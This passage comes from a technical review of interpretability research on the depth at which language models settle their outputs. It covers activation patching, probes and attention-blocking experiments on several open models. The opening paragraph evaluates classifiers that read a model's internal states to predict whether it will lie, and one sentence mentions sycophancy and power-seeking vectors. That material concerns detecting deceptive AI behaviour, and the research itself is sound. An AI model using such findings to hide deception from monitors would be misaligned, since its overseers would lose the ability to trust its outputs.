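Chance is too low a baseline here, because much of the answer can be inferred from the system prompt alone. A classifier that could detect only whether the prompt asks for honesty would get every honest run right and have to guess between the other two classes. With equal classes, it would score 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or about 67%. The 68% for transfer from explicit to role-playing lies is almost the same, the 77% on unseen prompts is modestly better, and the 90% is well above it. The trajectories probably contain information about the outcome, but the transfer results are weak evidence that it takes the same form in both kinds of lying. The classifier also had access to the late layers, so its accuracy doesn't show how early a lie becomes predictable.

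### Money soon or money later

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, with no deception involved. A typical prompt offers $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. It may also set a time horizon, for example by asking for the option with the greatest benefit within eight months. They ran 4,588 such prompts, with horizons ranging from seconds to centuries, through the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

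They fitted PCA separately at each of 15 layers and flipped the signs of components where needed to match neighbouring layers. At the last token before the choice, the first-component values for short-term and long-term choices stayed close together for about 20 layers. The values began to separate near layer 21 and were fully separated by layer 24. They did not sample layer 22, and they present the plots as descriptive, without a formal test of separation.

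Activation patching marked nearly the same layers. The experimenters used 71 pairs of prompts that led to different preferences, and measured how much of the difference a patch restored:

recovery = (y(patched) − y(recipient)) / (y(donor) − y(recipient))

Here y is the answer margin, the donor is the run that supplies the state, and the recipient is the run that receives it. When they patched the residual stream at the last token before the choice, recovery rose steeply between layers 19 and 24 and then stayed close to 1. The states therefore separate in the plot at about the same depth where swapping them starts to change the choice. This match is much stronger evidence than a plot alone.

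Attention in layer 24 had the largest effect of any single component. Replacing its output with the output from the other run removed about 56% of the difference in margin. Attention in layer 21 was next at about 31%, followed by the MLPs in layers 35 and 31. The start of the transition is less certain than its end. For one closely examined pair, the paper gives a recovery of about 0.5 at layer 19 in one passage but about 0.1 at layer 20 in another.

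In that pair, one prompt stated an eight-month horizon and the other stated none. Patching disrupted the original choice most at the tokens stating the horizon, and restored it most at the start of the response. Patching attention outputs had little effect anywhere except at the start of the response. This is consistent with attention near the response retrieving the horizon from earlier in the prompt.

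In another task, patching had its main effect in an overlapping band of layers. The model had to say whether a goal was short-term or long-term, with pairs such as cooking a warm dinner for the family and becoming a top chef in the city. Patching the final token's state had no effect on the margin through layer 19 but recovered about 80% of the difference by layer 27. Layers 20 to 24 may process time in both tasks, or they may just be where this model brings the answer to any two-way question to the last position. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave the second possibility open.

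### Earlier separation at other tokens

The same study found much earlier separation at the tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. At the marker that closes the user's message, the states were ordered by time horizon, but those leading to short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily. Three tokens later, at the word "assistant", the two groups separated in the early layers and stayed separate. At the line break after that word, they were separable even at layer 0.

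The separation after layer 0 more likely reflects something in the prompt that predicts the choice, since the model can't have compared the two options by then. The line break is the same token in every prompt, so its state at that point can differ only through what one attention layer has copied from the other tokens' initial vectors and how one MLP has processed it. In a related test of 960 prompts, the model always chose the long-term option for horizons of ten years or more and never for a horizon of six months. For horizons of one to five years, it nearly always chose whichever option came first. The stated horizon and the order of the options therefore nearly determine the choice, and both are already present in the prompt.

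A linear probe gave yet another depth. It classified whether the text at the end of the prompt described a short-term or a long-term option. On prompts whose options contained no time words, its accuracy passed 95% at around layer 17 and peaked at 99.2% at layer 26. The first two principal components showed no separation on these prompts, so PCA again missed a difference. But the probe measured how the model represents an option, not which one it would choose.

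The experimenters then took the difference between the average layer-26 states for the two kinds of option and added it to the model's state at various layers. This shifted preferences most at layers 19 to 22. It shifted them much less at layer 26, where the probe worked best, because most of the processing that uses this information has probably happened by then.

### Refusing or making something up

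When a model doesn't know an answer, it may decline to give one or confabulate, meaning it confidently gives a wrong one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, on 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and declined to answer 147.

Kazei examined the state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. In a plot of the first two principal components, the kinds of response were heavily mixed at layer 14, but refusals formed a distinct cluster by layer 28. A probe separating refusals from wrong answers improved with depth and did best at the last layer.

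Some of this separation could come from the questions. All 147 refusals were responses to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions mention a year. Kazei therefore trained other classifiers on features of the question alone, such as its words, length and subject. The probe beat the best of them by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the advantage was 2.2 points, within the variation between test splits. This shows that in the first two models the state contains information about the coming refusal that those features miss.

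The late cluster doesn't reliably show when the model settles on refusing. Many of the refusals begin similarly, often with "As", and trajectories toward responses with different first words must differ at the last layer, whether they diverged early or late.

Interventions also suggest that the late direction controls how a response starts rather than what the model knows. Pushing the late-layer state towards refusal made Qwen3-1.7B start every response with a typical refusal opening, but only about a third of these responses went on to decline. Forcing the same opening without changing the state led to the same proportion declining. Pushing the state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into confabulations and left correct answers intact.

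### One layer for all models?

In an older, informal experiment on Llama 2, representations of several behaviours, including sycophancy and power-seeking, appeared to diverge near layer 11, which might seem to support a common depth. For each behaviour, the experimenter computed a vector at each layer by subtracting the average state for multiple-choice answers without the behaviour from the average for answers that showed it. In a PCA plot, the vectors from below layer 8 lay close together, and the later ones traced an inverted U that peaked at layer 11 or 12.

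Layer 11 is close to the layer 9 that Yang and colleagues found, but the plot doesn't show when trajectories toward two responses part. Each point was a difference between two groups of states, so the curve shows how that difference changes with depth. PCA also tends to turn smooth paths into arches, even for random walks.

The recent results are easier to compare as shares of the stack:

| Model and contrast | Measurement | Layer | Share of depth |
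|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, honesty or lying | Trajectories start to part | 9 of 32 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, honesty or lying | Most influential heads | 13–15 of 32 | 41–47% |
| Qwen3-4B, short or long term | First-component values start to part | 21 of 36 | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B, short or long term | First-component values fully apart | 24 of 36 | 67% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, refusal or confabulation | Responses still mixed in the plot | 14 of 28 | 50% |
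| Qwen3-1.7B, refusal or confabulation | Refusals in their own cluster | 28 of 28 | 100% |

The differences don't show that Llama settles its output at an earlier layer than Qwen, because the tasks and the tests both differ. The lying runs have different instructions from the start, so their trajectories can part as soon as the instruction affects the states, while a choice between two payments requires the model to combine several parts of the prompt. A separation by definition begins before it is complete, and a cluster may appear in a plot many layers after a probe could have found the difference.

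Results from a single model vary almost as widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, honest and lying runs diverge near layer 9. Zou and colleagues could tell from about layer 13 whether the model would report a change to its internal states, but clusters by the position of that change appeared only at layer 17. Aravindan and Kejriwal place the choice of a multiple-choice letter at layer 18. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, short-term and long-term choices diverge at layer 0 or layer 21, depending on the token.

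Relative depth can be consistent across models when the task and the test stay the same. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated their patching experiment on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In every one, patching the residual stream recovered half of the difference at 65 to 70% of the depth and nearly all of it by 80%, although the layer numbers differed between models. Some of the smallest models may barely have distinguished the paired prompts, so the size of their recovery is unreliable, but the depth at which it occurred is less so. The result supports a typical depth for this kind of choice within one family of models, but there is no comparable evidence for other families or for lying and refusal.

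## Does the output depend on the layer where the answer appears?

Lenses, probes and plots show what a state contains. To test whether the output depends on that state, experimenters change the state and check how the output changes, usually with activation patching at each layer in turn. This layer sweep uses two prompts of equal length that differ in one place, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is".

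### Two curves that cross

Suppose the Japan run is the donor and the France run is the recipient. The experimenter copies one state from donor to recipient at some layer, runs the later layers, and records the output. They repeat this at every layer for both the source token, where the prompts differ, and the last position.

Copying the source token's state at the first layer has the same effect as editing the prompt, so the output becomes "Tokyo". Copying it at the last layer has no effect, because no attention layer remains to carry it to the last position. Copying the last position's state instead has no effect in the early layers and starts to change the output somewhere in the middle. If the effect of copying the source token falls at the same layer where the effect of copying the last position rises, attention has probably moved the relevant information from one to the other around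 that layer.

Real curves can also overlap or have a gap between them. If attention first moves the information to a token in between, there are a few layers where neither copy changes the answer. The same happens when the model needs the donor's signal at both positions, which Heimersheim and Nanda compare to an AND gate. If the signal at either position is enough, as in an OR gate, each copy changes the answer on its own at the same layer.

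Experimenters measure partial effects with the normalised effect, which is the change in margin divided by the gap between the two runs' margins, as in the temporal-choice study. Suppose the margin is the score of "Tokyo" minus that of "Paris", and it is −3 in the recipient run and +5 in the donor run. If a copy at layer 15 brings the recipient's margin to −1, the effect is 2/8 = 0.25. If a copy at layer 20 brings it to +3, the effect is 6/8 = 0.75. The answer changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo" when the margin passes zero, which here corresponds to an effect of 3/8 = 0.375.

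Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, note that the ratio typically lies between 0 and 1, but a patch can push it outside that range. The ratio can also mislead when the model gets the donor prompt wrong, because the denominator may then be negative, in which case a patch that makes the answer worse raises the ratio. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) avoids this by using the denominator's absolute value. A patch can also raise the ratio by damaging the recipient's state. If the damage leaves the model favouring neither city, the margin rises from −3 to 0 and the ratio is 0.375, although the patch has transferred no information about Tokyo. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers' scores separately.

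The result also depends on how experimenters create the second run. Some use the same prompt and add random noise to the input vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a different subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared when they swapped subjects instead. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swaps.

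### Why a late copy must work

Because the unembedding uses only the last position's state, that position's curve must reach 1 after the last layer, wherever the model computed the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer produces "Prize" from the two words. If the experimenter runs the model on random words and restores only the neuron's output, "Prize" comes back, so this experiment misses the head. Only the opposite experiment, which corrupts one part at a time in the original run, shows that the model also needs the head.

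To locate the computation, experimenters need to patch smaller parts of the model. They can replace the output of a single attention head or MLP, which contains only what that component adds to the residual stream. That output still depends on earlier components, so they sometimes use path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen later component.

The output does not always depend on the layer where a probe can read the answer. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave Qwen3-1.7B long sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models. These models move at random between unobserved states and emit a symbol at each step. A symbol may only hint at the current state, so a good predictor has to keep estimating it. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, a linear probe could recover the ideal estimate from Qwen's first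 few layers. Yet in layers 0 to 2, replacing Qwen's entire internal state at the probed position with the one from another sequence did not change the prediction to the one that fit that sequence. The copied state contained everything the probe could have read, so Qwen must have based its prediction on other positions.

In higher layers, both the full copy and a far smaller edit worked. The smaller edit was the least change that makes the probe output the donor's estimate. This is good evidence that the later layers use the information the probe decodes there.

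Dai and colleagues present OLMo-2-1B as another model with readable information that it doesn't use, because a probe could read the estimate but even full copies from a donor run failed to produce the expected prediction. However, a full copy at the top layer must reproduce the donor's output, so if it failed there, the donor run can't have produced the expected prediction either. The experiment scored patches against the ideal prediction, and OLMo did poorly on the task. The result suggests that OLMo doesn't turn the estimate into good predictions, but it can't show at which layer the answer becomes fixed.

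### Where a fact leaves its source token

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) present a viewer for reading and editing a model's states, and use it to test Gemma-3-4B-it layer by layer. The model has 34 layers. One prompt gives five examples of countries and their capitals, followed by "Q: Russia" and "A:". Replacing the state at "Russia" with the state at "Japan" from a matching prompt changed the answer to "Tokyo" up to layer 21. From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow". In a test of 20 pairs of countries, copying the states at the tokens after the country's name began to work better than copying those at the name itself at about the same depth. They call this point the handoff.

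They could force an answer much earlier. They took the logit-lens vector for another capital, scaled it to the length of the state at the last position, and added it to that state. When they did this at layer 7 or later, that capital became the top prediction in at least 90% of cases. The added vector is large and passes up the residual stream to the unembedding, so the result doesn't mean that Gemma normally computes its answer by layer 7. It shows that an experimenter can impose an answer about 15 layers before the model computes its own.

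The J-lens vector for the same capital reached 90% only from layer 28 onward. The J-lens did better for edits at the country's token. Swapping the J-lens vectors of two countries at layer 20 made the model output the other country's capital for 73% of pairs, compared with 2% for logit-lens vectors. In the lower and middle layers, the two lenses' vectors for a word point in very different directions, and only the J-lens vector reflects effects on later tokens.

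Some of these edits fail even where the model clearly depends on the word. In antonym and French translation tasks, exchanging lens vectors worked at most 7% of the time, but copying the word's whole state worked 80 to 88% of the time. A lens-based edit may have no effect because the lens has the wrong direction for that word.

### Readable at two tokens

Zahedi and colleagues also used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They analyzed only the questions Gemma answered correctly, which were 25 of 46 about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. For the US cities, the state's name entered the J-lens's top five at a median of layer 7 at the city's token. At the last position, the state's name entered the top five at layer 23 and the capital at layer 27.

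Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the "Dallas" token in layer 21 changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Across 40 pairs of US cities, such swaps gave the new state's capital 92% of the time, about as often as copying the city's whole hidden-state vector. Swapping the city names themselves worked only 65% of the time, so the US state seems to matter more than the city name at that token. At the last position, where "Texas" was also readable, swapping the state gave the new capital at most 8% of the time at any layer.

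A lens alone would not have revealed this difference. The order in which words become readable can also mislead. For cities outside the US, swapping the country at the city's token gave the new country's capital 98% of the time, which a purely memorised link from city to capital would not explain. Yet the capital usually became readable at the last position no later than the country, as if the model had memorised such a link.

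For these questions, the output switched from depending on the city's state to depending on the last position's state between layers 24 and 25. Copying the city's whole state from a question about Oakland changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the last position's whole state changed it only from layer 25 on. In the Dallas question, the J-lens still ranked "Texas" first at the last position in layer 25 and did not rank "Austin" first until layer 31. The output therefore depended on the last position several layers before the J-lens ranked the answer first there, much as Wiegreffe and colleagues found with multiple-choice labels.

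Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model uses the intermediate step only at the city's token. The large difference in success rates supports this, but the swap at the last position may have failed for another reason. In the Dallas question, that swap made the model answer "California". The J-lens and logit-lens vectors become more alike in these upper layers, so the swap may mainly have made "California" a more likely output, regardless of how the last position was using the information about Texas. By layer 25 the last position contains the information needed for the answer, but this could be the capital in a form the lens can't read or some other representation of the state from which the remaining layers derive the capital. The results come from one model and a few dozen questions, and they don't show which of these it is.

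### How "not" reaches the answer

Information can be readable ten layers before the step that uses it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each paired with a version without the negation. The 648 pairs come from 162 questions, each phrased four ways. The paper focuses mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers.

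By layer 4 of Llama, a linear classifier could predict almost perfectly from the state at "amphibian" whether the prompt contained "not". This is easy to detect, because attention only has to copy a nearby word. To find out where the negation affects the answer, the experimenters let the last position attend only to itself and the first token, in a few layers at a time. The first token carries no information about the question. In Llama these two tokens already receive about 80% of the last position's attention, so the restriction probably disrupts the model less than it might seem.

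Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when the restricted layers were around layer 14. Path patching, which replaced attention outputs with those from the version without "not", also pointed to the middle layers. The logit lens, applied to the attention outputs there, often showed the opposite of the negated idea, such as "solid" for "not gas". A language model judge found related words for over 80% of the prompts, most often at layer 14. The criterion was lenient, since one match among the top ten tokens in any of nine layers was enough.

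The final answer takes shape later, with MLPs between about layers 17 and 25 contributing most to the right answer's margin. Zhou and colleagues checked roughly 20 prompts by hand and, in eight of them, found interpretable MLP features that promoted the negated idea. So in this one model, the negation is readable at layer 4, reaches the last position around layer 14 and keeps affecting the scores for another ten layers.

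Some of the attention in later layers lowers accuracy on negated prompts. Llama preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of these prompts, compared with 95.2% of the others. Restricting attention around layer 17 improved accuracy, apparently because heads there promote words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", even when the prompt contains "not". Restricting attention from a chosen layer through the last layer raised accuracy to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts, which inflates these figures, but the gains are too large to be explained by that alone.

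### From processing the prompt to forming a prediction

The handoff may be part of a broader change in what the layers do. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) looked for such a change in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 144 calendar questions of the form "Two months from March is".

They edited states by adding differences between averages instead of copying a state from a single run. To change the input, they subtracted the average state at one month's token from the average at another's and added the difference to the state at the month in the prompt. To change the prediction, they grouped prompts by the month the model answered and added the difference between two groups' average last-position states to the state at the last position. Edits to the input shifted the margin most in roughly the first two-thirds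 of the layers, and edits to the last position shifted it most in the final third. Editing the number of months instead of the starting month gave the same pattern.

In Gemma, by contrast, Zahedi and colleagues could impose an answer at the last position from layer 7. The results are compatible because Haim and McNamee took their vectors from the model's own states. In early layers, the last position probably contains little about the coming answer, so the difference between groups has little to transfer. A lens vector with the same length as the state, however, supplies an answer that the model hasn't yet computed.

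Haim and McNamee then changed only the direction of a state and kept its length. At the last position, this still worked in the final third of the layers. Changing only the length never worked, either at the last position or at the input tokens. The failure at the last position makes sense because the final normalisation removes most differences in length, leaving the unembedding to depend on direction. More surprisingly, changing only the direction also failed for input tokens at every layer, even though each block normalises what it reads there. The edit replaced the token's whole direction with an average, so it may have erased what the token had gathered about the rest of the question. This explanation is less plausible in the first few layers, where the token has gathered little.

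Outside the calendar task, they compared the directions of states in 1,000 Wikipedia passages. At about the depth where last-position edits took over, the angle between two different tokens' states began to track how much the model's predictions at those tokens differed. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the shift is not limited to arithmetic with months.

*We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026), first released as *Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment*, reports that whole-state swaps take effect at a similar depth in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Swaps had almost no effect before 62 to 71% of the way through the layers and flipped the output from there on. The transition did not appear when the swapped-in states were random vectors of matching length, the run's own states or states from shuffled positions. In the two larger models, the transition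 also held across patch strengths and random seeds.

These are small models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters, and GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so one layer is 8% of its depth. On its own, the study would be weak evidence about larger models. But several experiments described so far put the change at a similar depth:

| Models and task | What changes at this depth | Share of depth |
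|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, capital of a country | Copying the country's state stops working | 65% |
| Gemma-3-4B, capital of a city's state | Copying the last position's state starts to work | 74% |
| Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, calendar questions | Edits to the last position become the stronger ones | about 67% |
| GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Swaps start to flip the output | 62–71% |
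| Nine Qwen3 models, sooner or later payment | Copying states recovers half of the margin | 65–70% |
| Olmo 7B, multiple-choice letter | Copying the last position's state switches the letter | 75% |

The agreement across such different tasks is impressive, but it probably depends on the fact that most of them require a short answer based on information earlier in the prompt, which the model has to process and then move to the last position. In the hidden Markov task, by contrast, the last token is itself a new observation, and copying the last position's state failed only in layers 0 to 2 of 28. It is therefore reasonable to expect a transition at two-thirds of the depth for short factual or multiple-choice answers, but this is not a fixed property of transformers.

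The negation result at layer 14 of 32 (44%) is consistent with the table. Restricting attention shows where some of the necessary information travels, but copying the whole state has its full effect only once all the information that distinguishes the two answers has arrived, which can take many more layers.

### Gradual probes and sudden flips

Probes tend to show representations changing gradually with depth, while patching often shows the output flipping between one layer and the next. The authors of the three-model swap study argue that both are right, since a representation can change continuously while the output it determines does not. Much of the contrast can come from how experimenters score the results. In this invented sweep, copying the last position's state two layers higher always adds 2 to the margin of "Tokyo" over "Paris":

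| Layer of the copy | Margin | Normalised effect | Probability of "Tokyo" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | −5 | 0 | 1% | Paris |
| 16 | −3 | 0.2 | 5% | Paris |
| 18 | −1 | 0.4 | 27% | Paris |
| 20 | +1 | 0.6 | 73% | Tokyo |
| 22 | +3 | 0.8 | 95% | Tokyo |
| 24 | +5 | 1 | 99% | Tokyo |

The probabilities are calculated as if every other answer had zero probability. The margin rises in a straight line, but the top answer changes abruptly between layers 18 and 20, when the margin crosses zero. The probability rises by 46 percentage points over those two layers and by only 4 over the last two. Layers 19 and 20 need not do anything different from the other layers to produce this change.

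Heimersheim and Nanda show the same effect in GPT-2 medium, with a prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is. A modest rise in the margin around layer 17 appears as a jump in the probability of the right answer. The answer's rank jumps around layer 15, where its score passes those of the last tokens ranked above it. They recommend the margin for exploring where an effect arises, because most components add to it roughly linearly. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers the fractional change in margin to the share of answers that flip.

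Some transitions are abrupt in the margin as well. The three-model study reports a large transfer of margin at its threshold, which a steady rise through zero would not produce. Such a jump is quite possible, because one attention layer can move decisive information all at once. In the temporal-choice study, a single attention layer accounted for more than half of the difference in margin. Averages can hide these jumps. If every prompt flips suddenly, but at layers scattered between 15 and 25, the share of flipped answers will rise gradually across that range. Margin curves for individual prompts are needed to tell sudden changes from gradual ones.

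Scoring only the top answer can also make a model seem to ignore information it uses. In the negation study, Llama chose the right answer to about half of the negated prompts, which looks like guessing. Yet adding "not" moved the margin in the right direction for 97.4% of the pairs, though often by too little to change the answer.

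## Do late layers go back to the prompt?

For short answers, copying the last position's state usually starts to switch the output at about two-thirds of the depth. The attention heads above that point keep running and can still read every earlier token. Take the invented prompt "Anna has a red cup and Ben has a blue cup. Ben's cup is", and suppose a head in an upper layer reads a colour word from it. This could be:

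- a late first reading, in which the head fetches "blue" and no lower layer had brought it to the last position
- a rereading, in which the last position already holds "blue" and the head reads it again
- a suppression, in which the last position leans towards "red" and the head finds "red" in the prompt and lowers its score

Rereading and suppression count as prompt revisiting if they affect the output. A late first reading doesn't count, because it happens before the model has settled on an answer.

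### What attention weights leave out

The easiest evidence to collect is attention weights, which show how each head divides its attention among the tokens. *AttentionRetriever* (2026) uses them to find relevant passages in long documents. The layers that scored the right paragraph highest were mostly in the second half of the stack. When later parts of a question depended on the answer to the first, earlier layers focused on the paragraph for the first part, and later layers ranked the paragraphs for the dependent parts higher. This is consistent with late layers reading some parts of the prompt for the first time, but the weights don't show whether the output depended on those readings.

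A head multiplies its weight on each token by a value vector computed from the state at that token, and adds up the results. A large weight on a short value vector therefore contributes very little. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the first token of a typical prompt, which is usually a marker for the start of the text. They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When there is no apostrophe, the head attends to the first token, whose value vector is very short, so it leaves the stream almost unchanged.

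Suppose an attention head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and the word "blue" a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.08 and "blue" contributes one of length 1, about 12 times as long, even though "blue" gets only a fifth of the attention.

The length of the vector that attention adds is also an unreliable guide, because a small addition can reverse a close choice and a large one can point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared this length with that of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. Attention's relative contribution dropped sharply around the middle of the stack and grew again in the last few layers.

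### The decisive test

An intervention can settle the matter for a given prompt and model:

1. Use patching to find the lowest layer from which copying the last position's state makes the output follow the donor.
2. Run the original prompt without any copying, but block the last position from reading earlier tokens in all layers above that one.
3. Compare the output and the answer margin with those of the normal run.

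If the output changes, the late layers were using the prompt after the patching test had declared the answer settled.

After the first step copies the donor's state into the last position, the upper heads can still read the recipient's prompt. If they reread it strongly enough to restore the recipient's answer, the copy would fail. A successful copy therefore rules out rereading that strong, but not weaker rereading or the use of content that both prompts share, such as the labels of multiple-choice options.

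In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that blocking attention to the first token severely damaged the model's performance, so they always let the model attend to it. The damage probably occurs because attention weights must sum to one, so blocking the first token, which has a short value vector, shifts its weight to tokens with longer ones.

Blocking attention to only some of the prompt's words can also understate their influence. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that accept images, kept the answer position from reading the question at any layer. When the question came last, accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532, because other tokens had already read the question and could pass on its content. Blocking the answer position from reading any earlier token except the first prevents this.

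### Sums that need no second look

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) came closest to running this test. Llama-3-8B, a base model with 32 layers, added two numbers whose three-digit sum fitted in one token. Copying the last position's state from a donor prompt into the run on another prompt always transferred the donor's sum when the copy was made after layer 17 or any later layer, and never when it was made after any of the first 16.

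Yan then removed attention from a chosen layer to the top by setting its output to zero at every position. On sums the model normally gets right, removing it from layers 17 to 32 reduced accuracy to about zero, while removing it from layers 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or higher. The paper describes attention as dispensable from layer 17 on, but these figures show that layer 17 is the last layer where the model needs it. That is also the layer after which the copy starts to work. So for these sums, the model doesn't need anything it reads after commitment to produce the answer. Yan scored only the final number, so rereading could still shift the margin without changing the result.

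Mamidanna and colleagues had found the same layer with a different method. They gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers and tested how little the model could read from other positions and still answer correctly. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere, so no position held information about the particular numbers at other positions. They let the last position read all the others in the next two layers, and only itself and the first token after that.

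The model still solved 99.5% of the problems it normally solves. Mamidanna and colleagues count layers from zero, so their two reading layers, 15 and 16, are layers 16 and 17 in Yan's numbering. Both studies therefore put the last necessary reading in the same layer. The correct sum did not clearly enter the logit lens's top three until around layer 24, so the last position can turn the numbers into a readable sum without taking more information from the prompt.

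Very few heads did the reading. Mamidanna and colleagues could remove 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers and keep 95.5% accuracy. Three of the most important heads each read a different one of the three numbers.

Under the same restrictions, the model did less well on multiplication, keeping 71% of its correct answers, and lost almost all of them on word problems and Python code. On word problems in which John has some cookies and Jane has some more, it kept only 0.5%. These losses don't prove that word problems need late reading, because the restrictions also removed most of the processing that the first 15 layers normally do on the text.

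### Following a pointer

In other tasks, computation at the last position first determines where the answer is, and the model retrieves it several layers later. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In the paper's stories, two characters in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds.

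They copied the final token's state from a second story into the model's run on the original. The second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. In their main example, the original story's answer is "coffee", its other drink is "beer", and the second story's answer is "tea". An output of "tea" would mean that the copied state held the answer itself, while "beer" would mean that it held only a pointer, something like "the first drink", which the model then followed in the original story.

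Copies at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced answers like "beer". Copies above layer 56 produced answers like "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore fetched the word between layers 52 and 56, 65 to 70% of the way through the network.

Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. While processing the story, the model stores a mark for "first" or "second" alongside each drink. Later it brings a matching mark to the last position, and attention uses it to find the drink. They suggest that this is useful because the model processes the story before the question, when any of the drinks might be needed. It therefore marks them all and retrieves one when it reaches the question.

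This result shows how the decisive test can mislead. Suppose the second prompt had contained the same story and asked about the other character. Copying the pointer and copying the answer would then have produced the same drink, and patching would have suggested that the model commits to its answer at about layer 34. Blocking the prompt above that layer would have destroyed the answer, and the experimenter would have mistaken a first reading for a rereading. The two prompts need to differ so that following the pointer gives a different output from copying the answer.

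Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, used such pairs with Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that accepts pictures. The pictures are strips of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and a typical question is which letter is inside the star. The model converts the picture into tokens, so the picture is part of the prompt.

Copying the donor's state at the colon before the answer had almost no effect up to layer 20. At layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter that its own picture showed at the donor's location. From layer 30 on, it gave the donor's letter in at least 95% of cases. The model thus finishes fetching the letter at about 83% of its depth.

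The colon position gets its pointer from the word "star" in the question, mostly through 16 heads in layers 19 to 23. When the experimenters blocked those heads from reading the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases. When they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers instead, it kept its answer in 99.8%. The colon position therefore reads the prompt at two depths, first to get a location from the question and then to get a letter from the picture.

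### Copying a name

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an even simpler task: having Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, repeat a name from its prompt. It uses 100 names, such as "Einstein" and "Emily Dickinson", in five templates. One template says that the person is the speaker's friend and asks for the friend's name.

To find which layers are sufficient, they let the answer position read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. They counted an answer as successful if it gave the name or another name for the same person. Windows in the first half of the model never succeeded. With 8-layer windows, success peaked around layer 20, collapsed near layer 24 and partly recovered towards the end. With 12-layer windows, success was highest near the end. The experiment used only one-token names in four templates, and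 they dropped some examples that already failed under part of the procedure.

To find which layers are necessary, they instead prevented the model from reading the name in eight layers at a time. This caused few or no failures in the first half of the layers and many in the second half, especially just past the midpoint and at the end. But it caused almost none near layer 24 in four of the five templates.

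Each group of layers can be enough on its own, yet the model often needs both, possibly because their contributions add up. Suppose a name needs a score of 3 to beat its rivals. If each group adds 4 for a familiar name, either group is enough. If each adds 2 for a less familiar name, the model needs both. Averaged over many names, each group would then look partly sufficient and partly necessary.

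The answer position also had to get the name from the name's own tokens. When He and colleagues blocked it from reading only those tokens, almost all the model's answers were wrong. Adding a fitting description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", produced more correct answers, though most were still wrong. A false description or the vague "a human" hardly helped. So the words around a name seldom store a usable copy of it.

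Those words still affect what the model attends to. When He and colleagues blocked attention from the surrounding words to the name, the late layers attended to the name much less in two of the templates, and the model often gave a wrong name or none. After they restored the answer position's attention to its usual level, almost all the answers referred to the right person again. This shows much more directly than the weights alone that the model depends on late attention to the name.

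The layers around layer 20 seem to be reading the prompt for the first time, even though they come late, since no window in the first half helped. The group of layers at the end could be rereading a name that the last position already holds. We can't tell from the results, because He and colleagues did not measure whether the answer was already settled between the two groups.

### Lowering the score of a candidate

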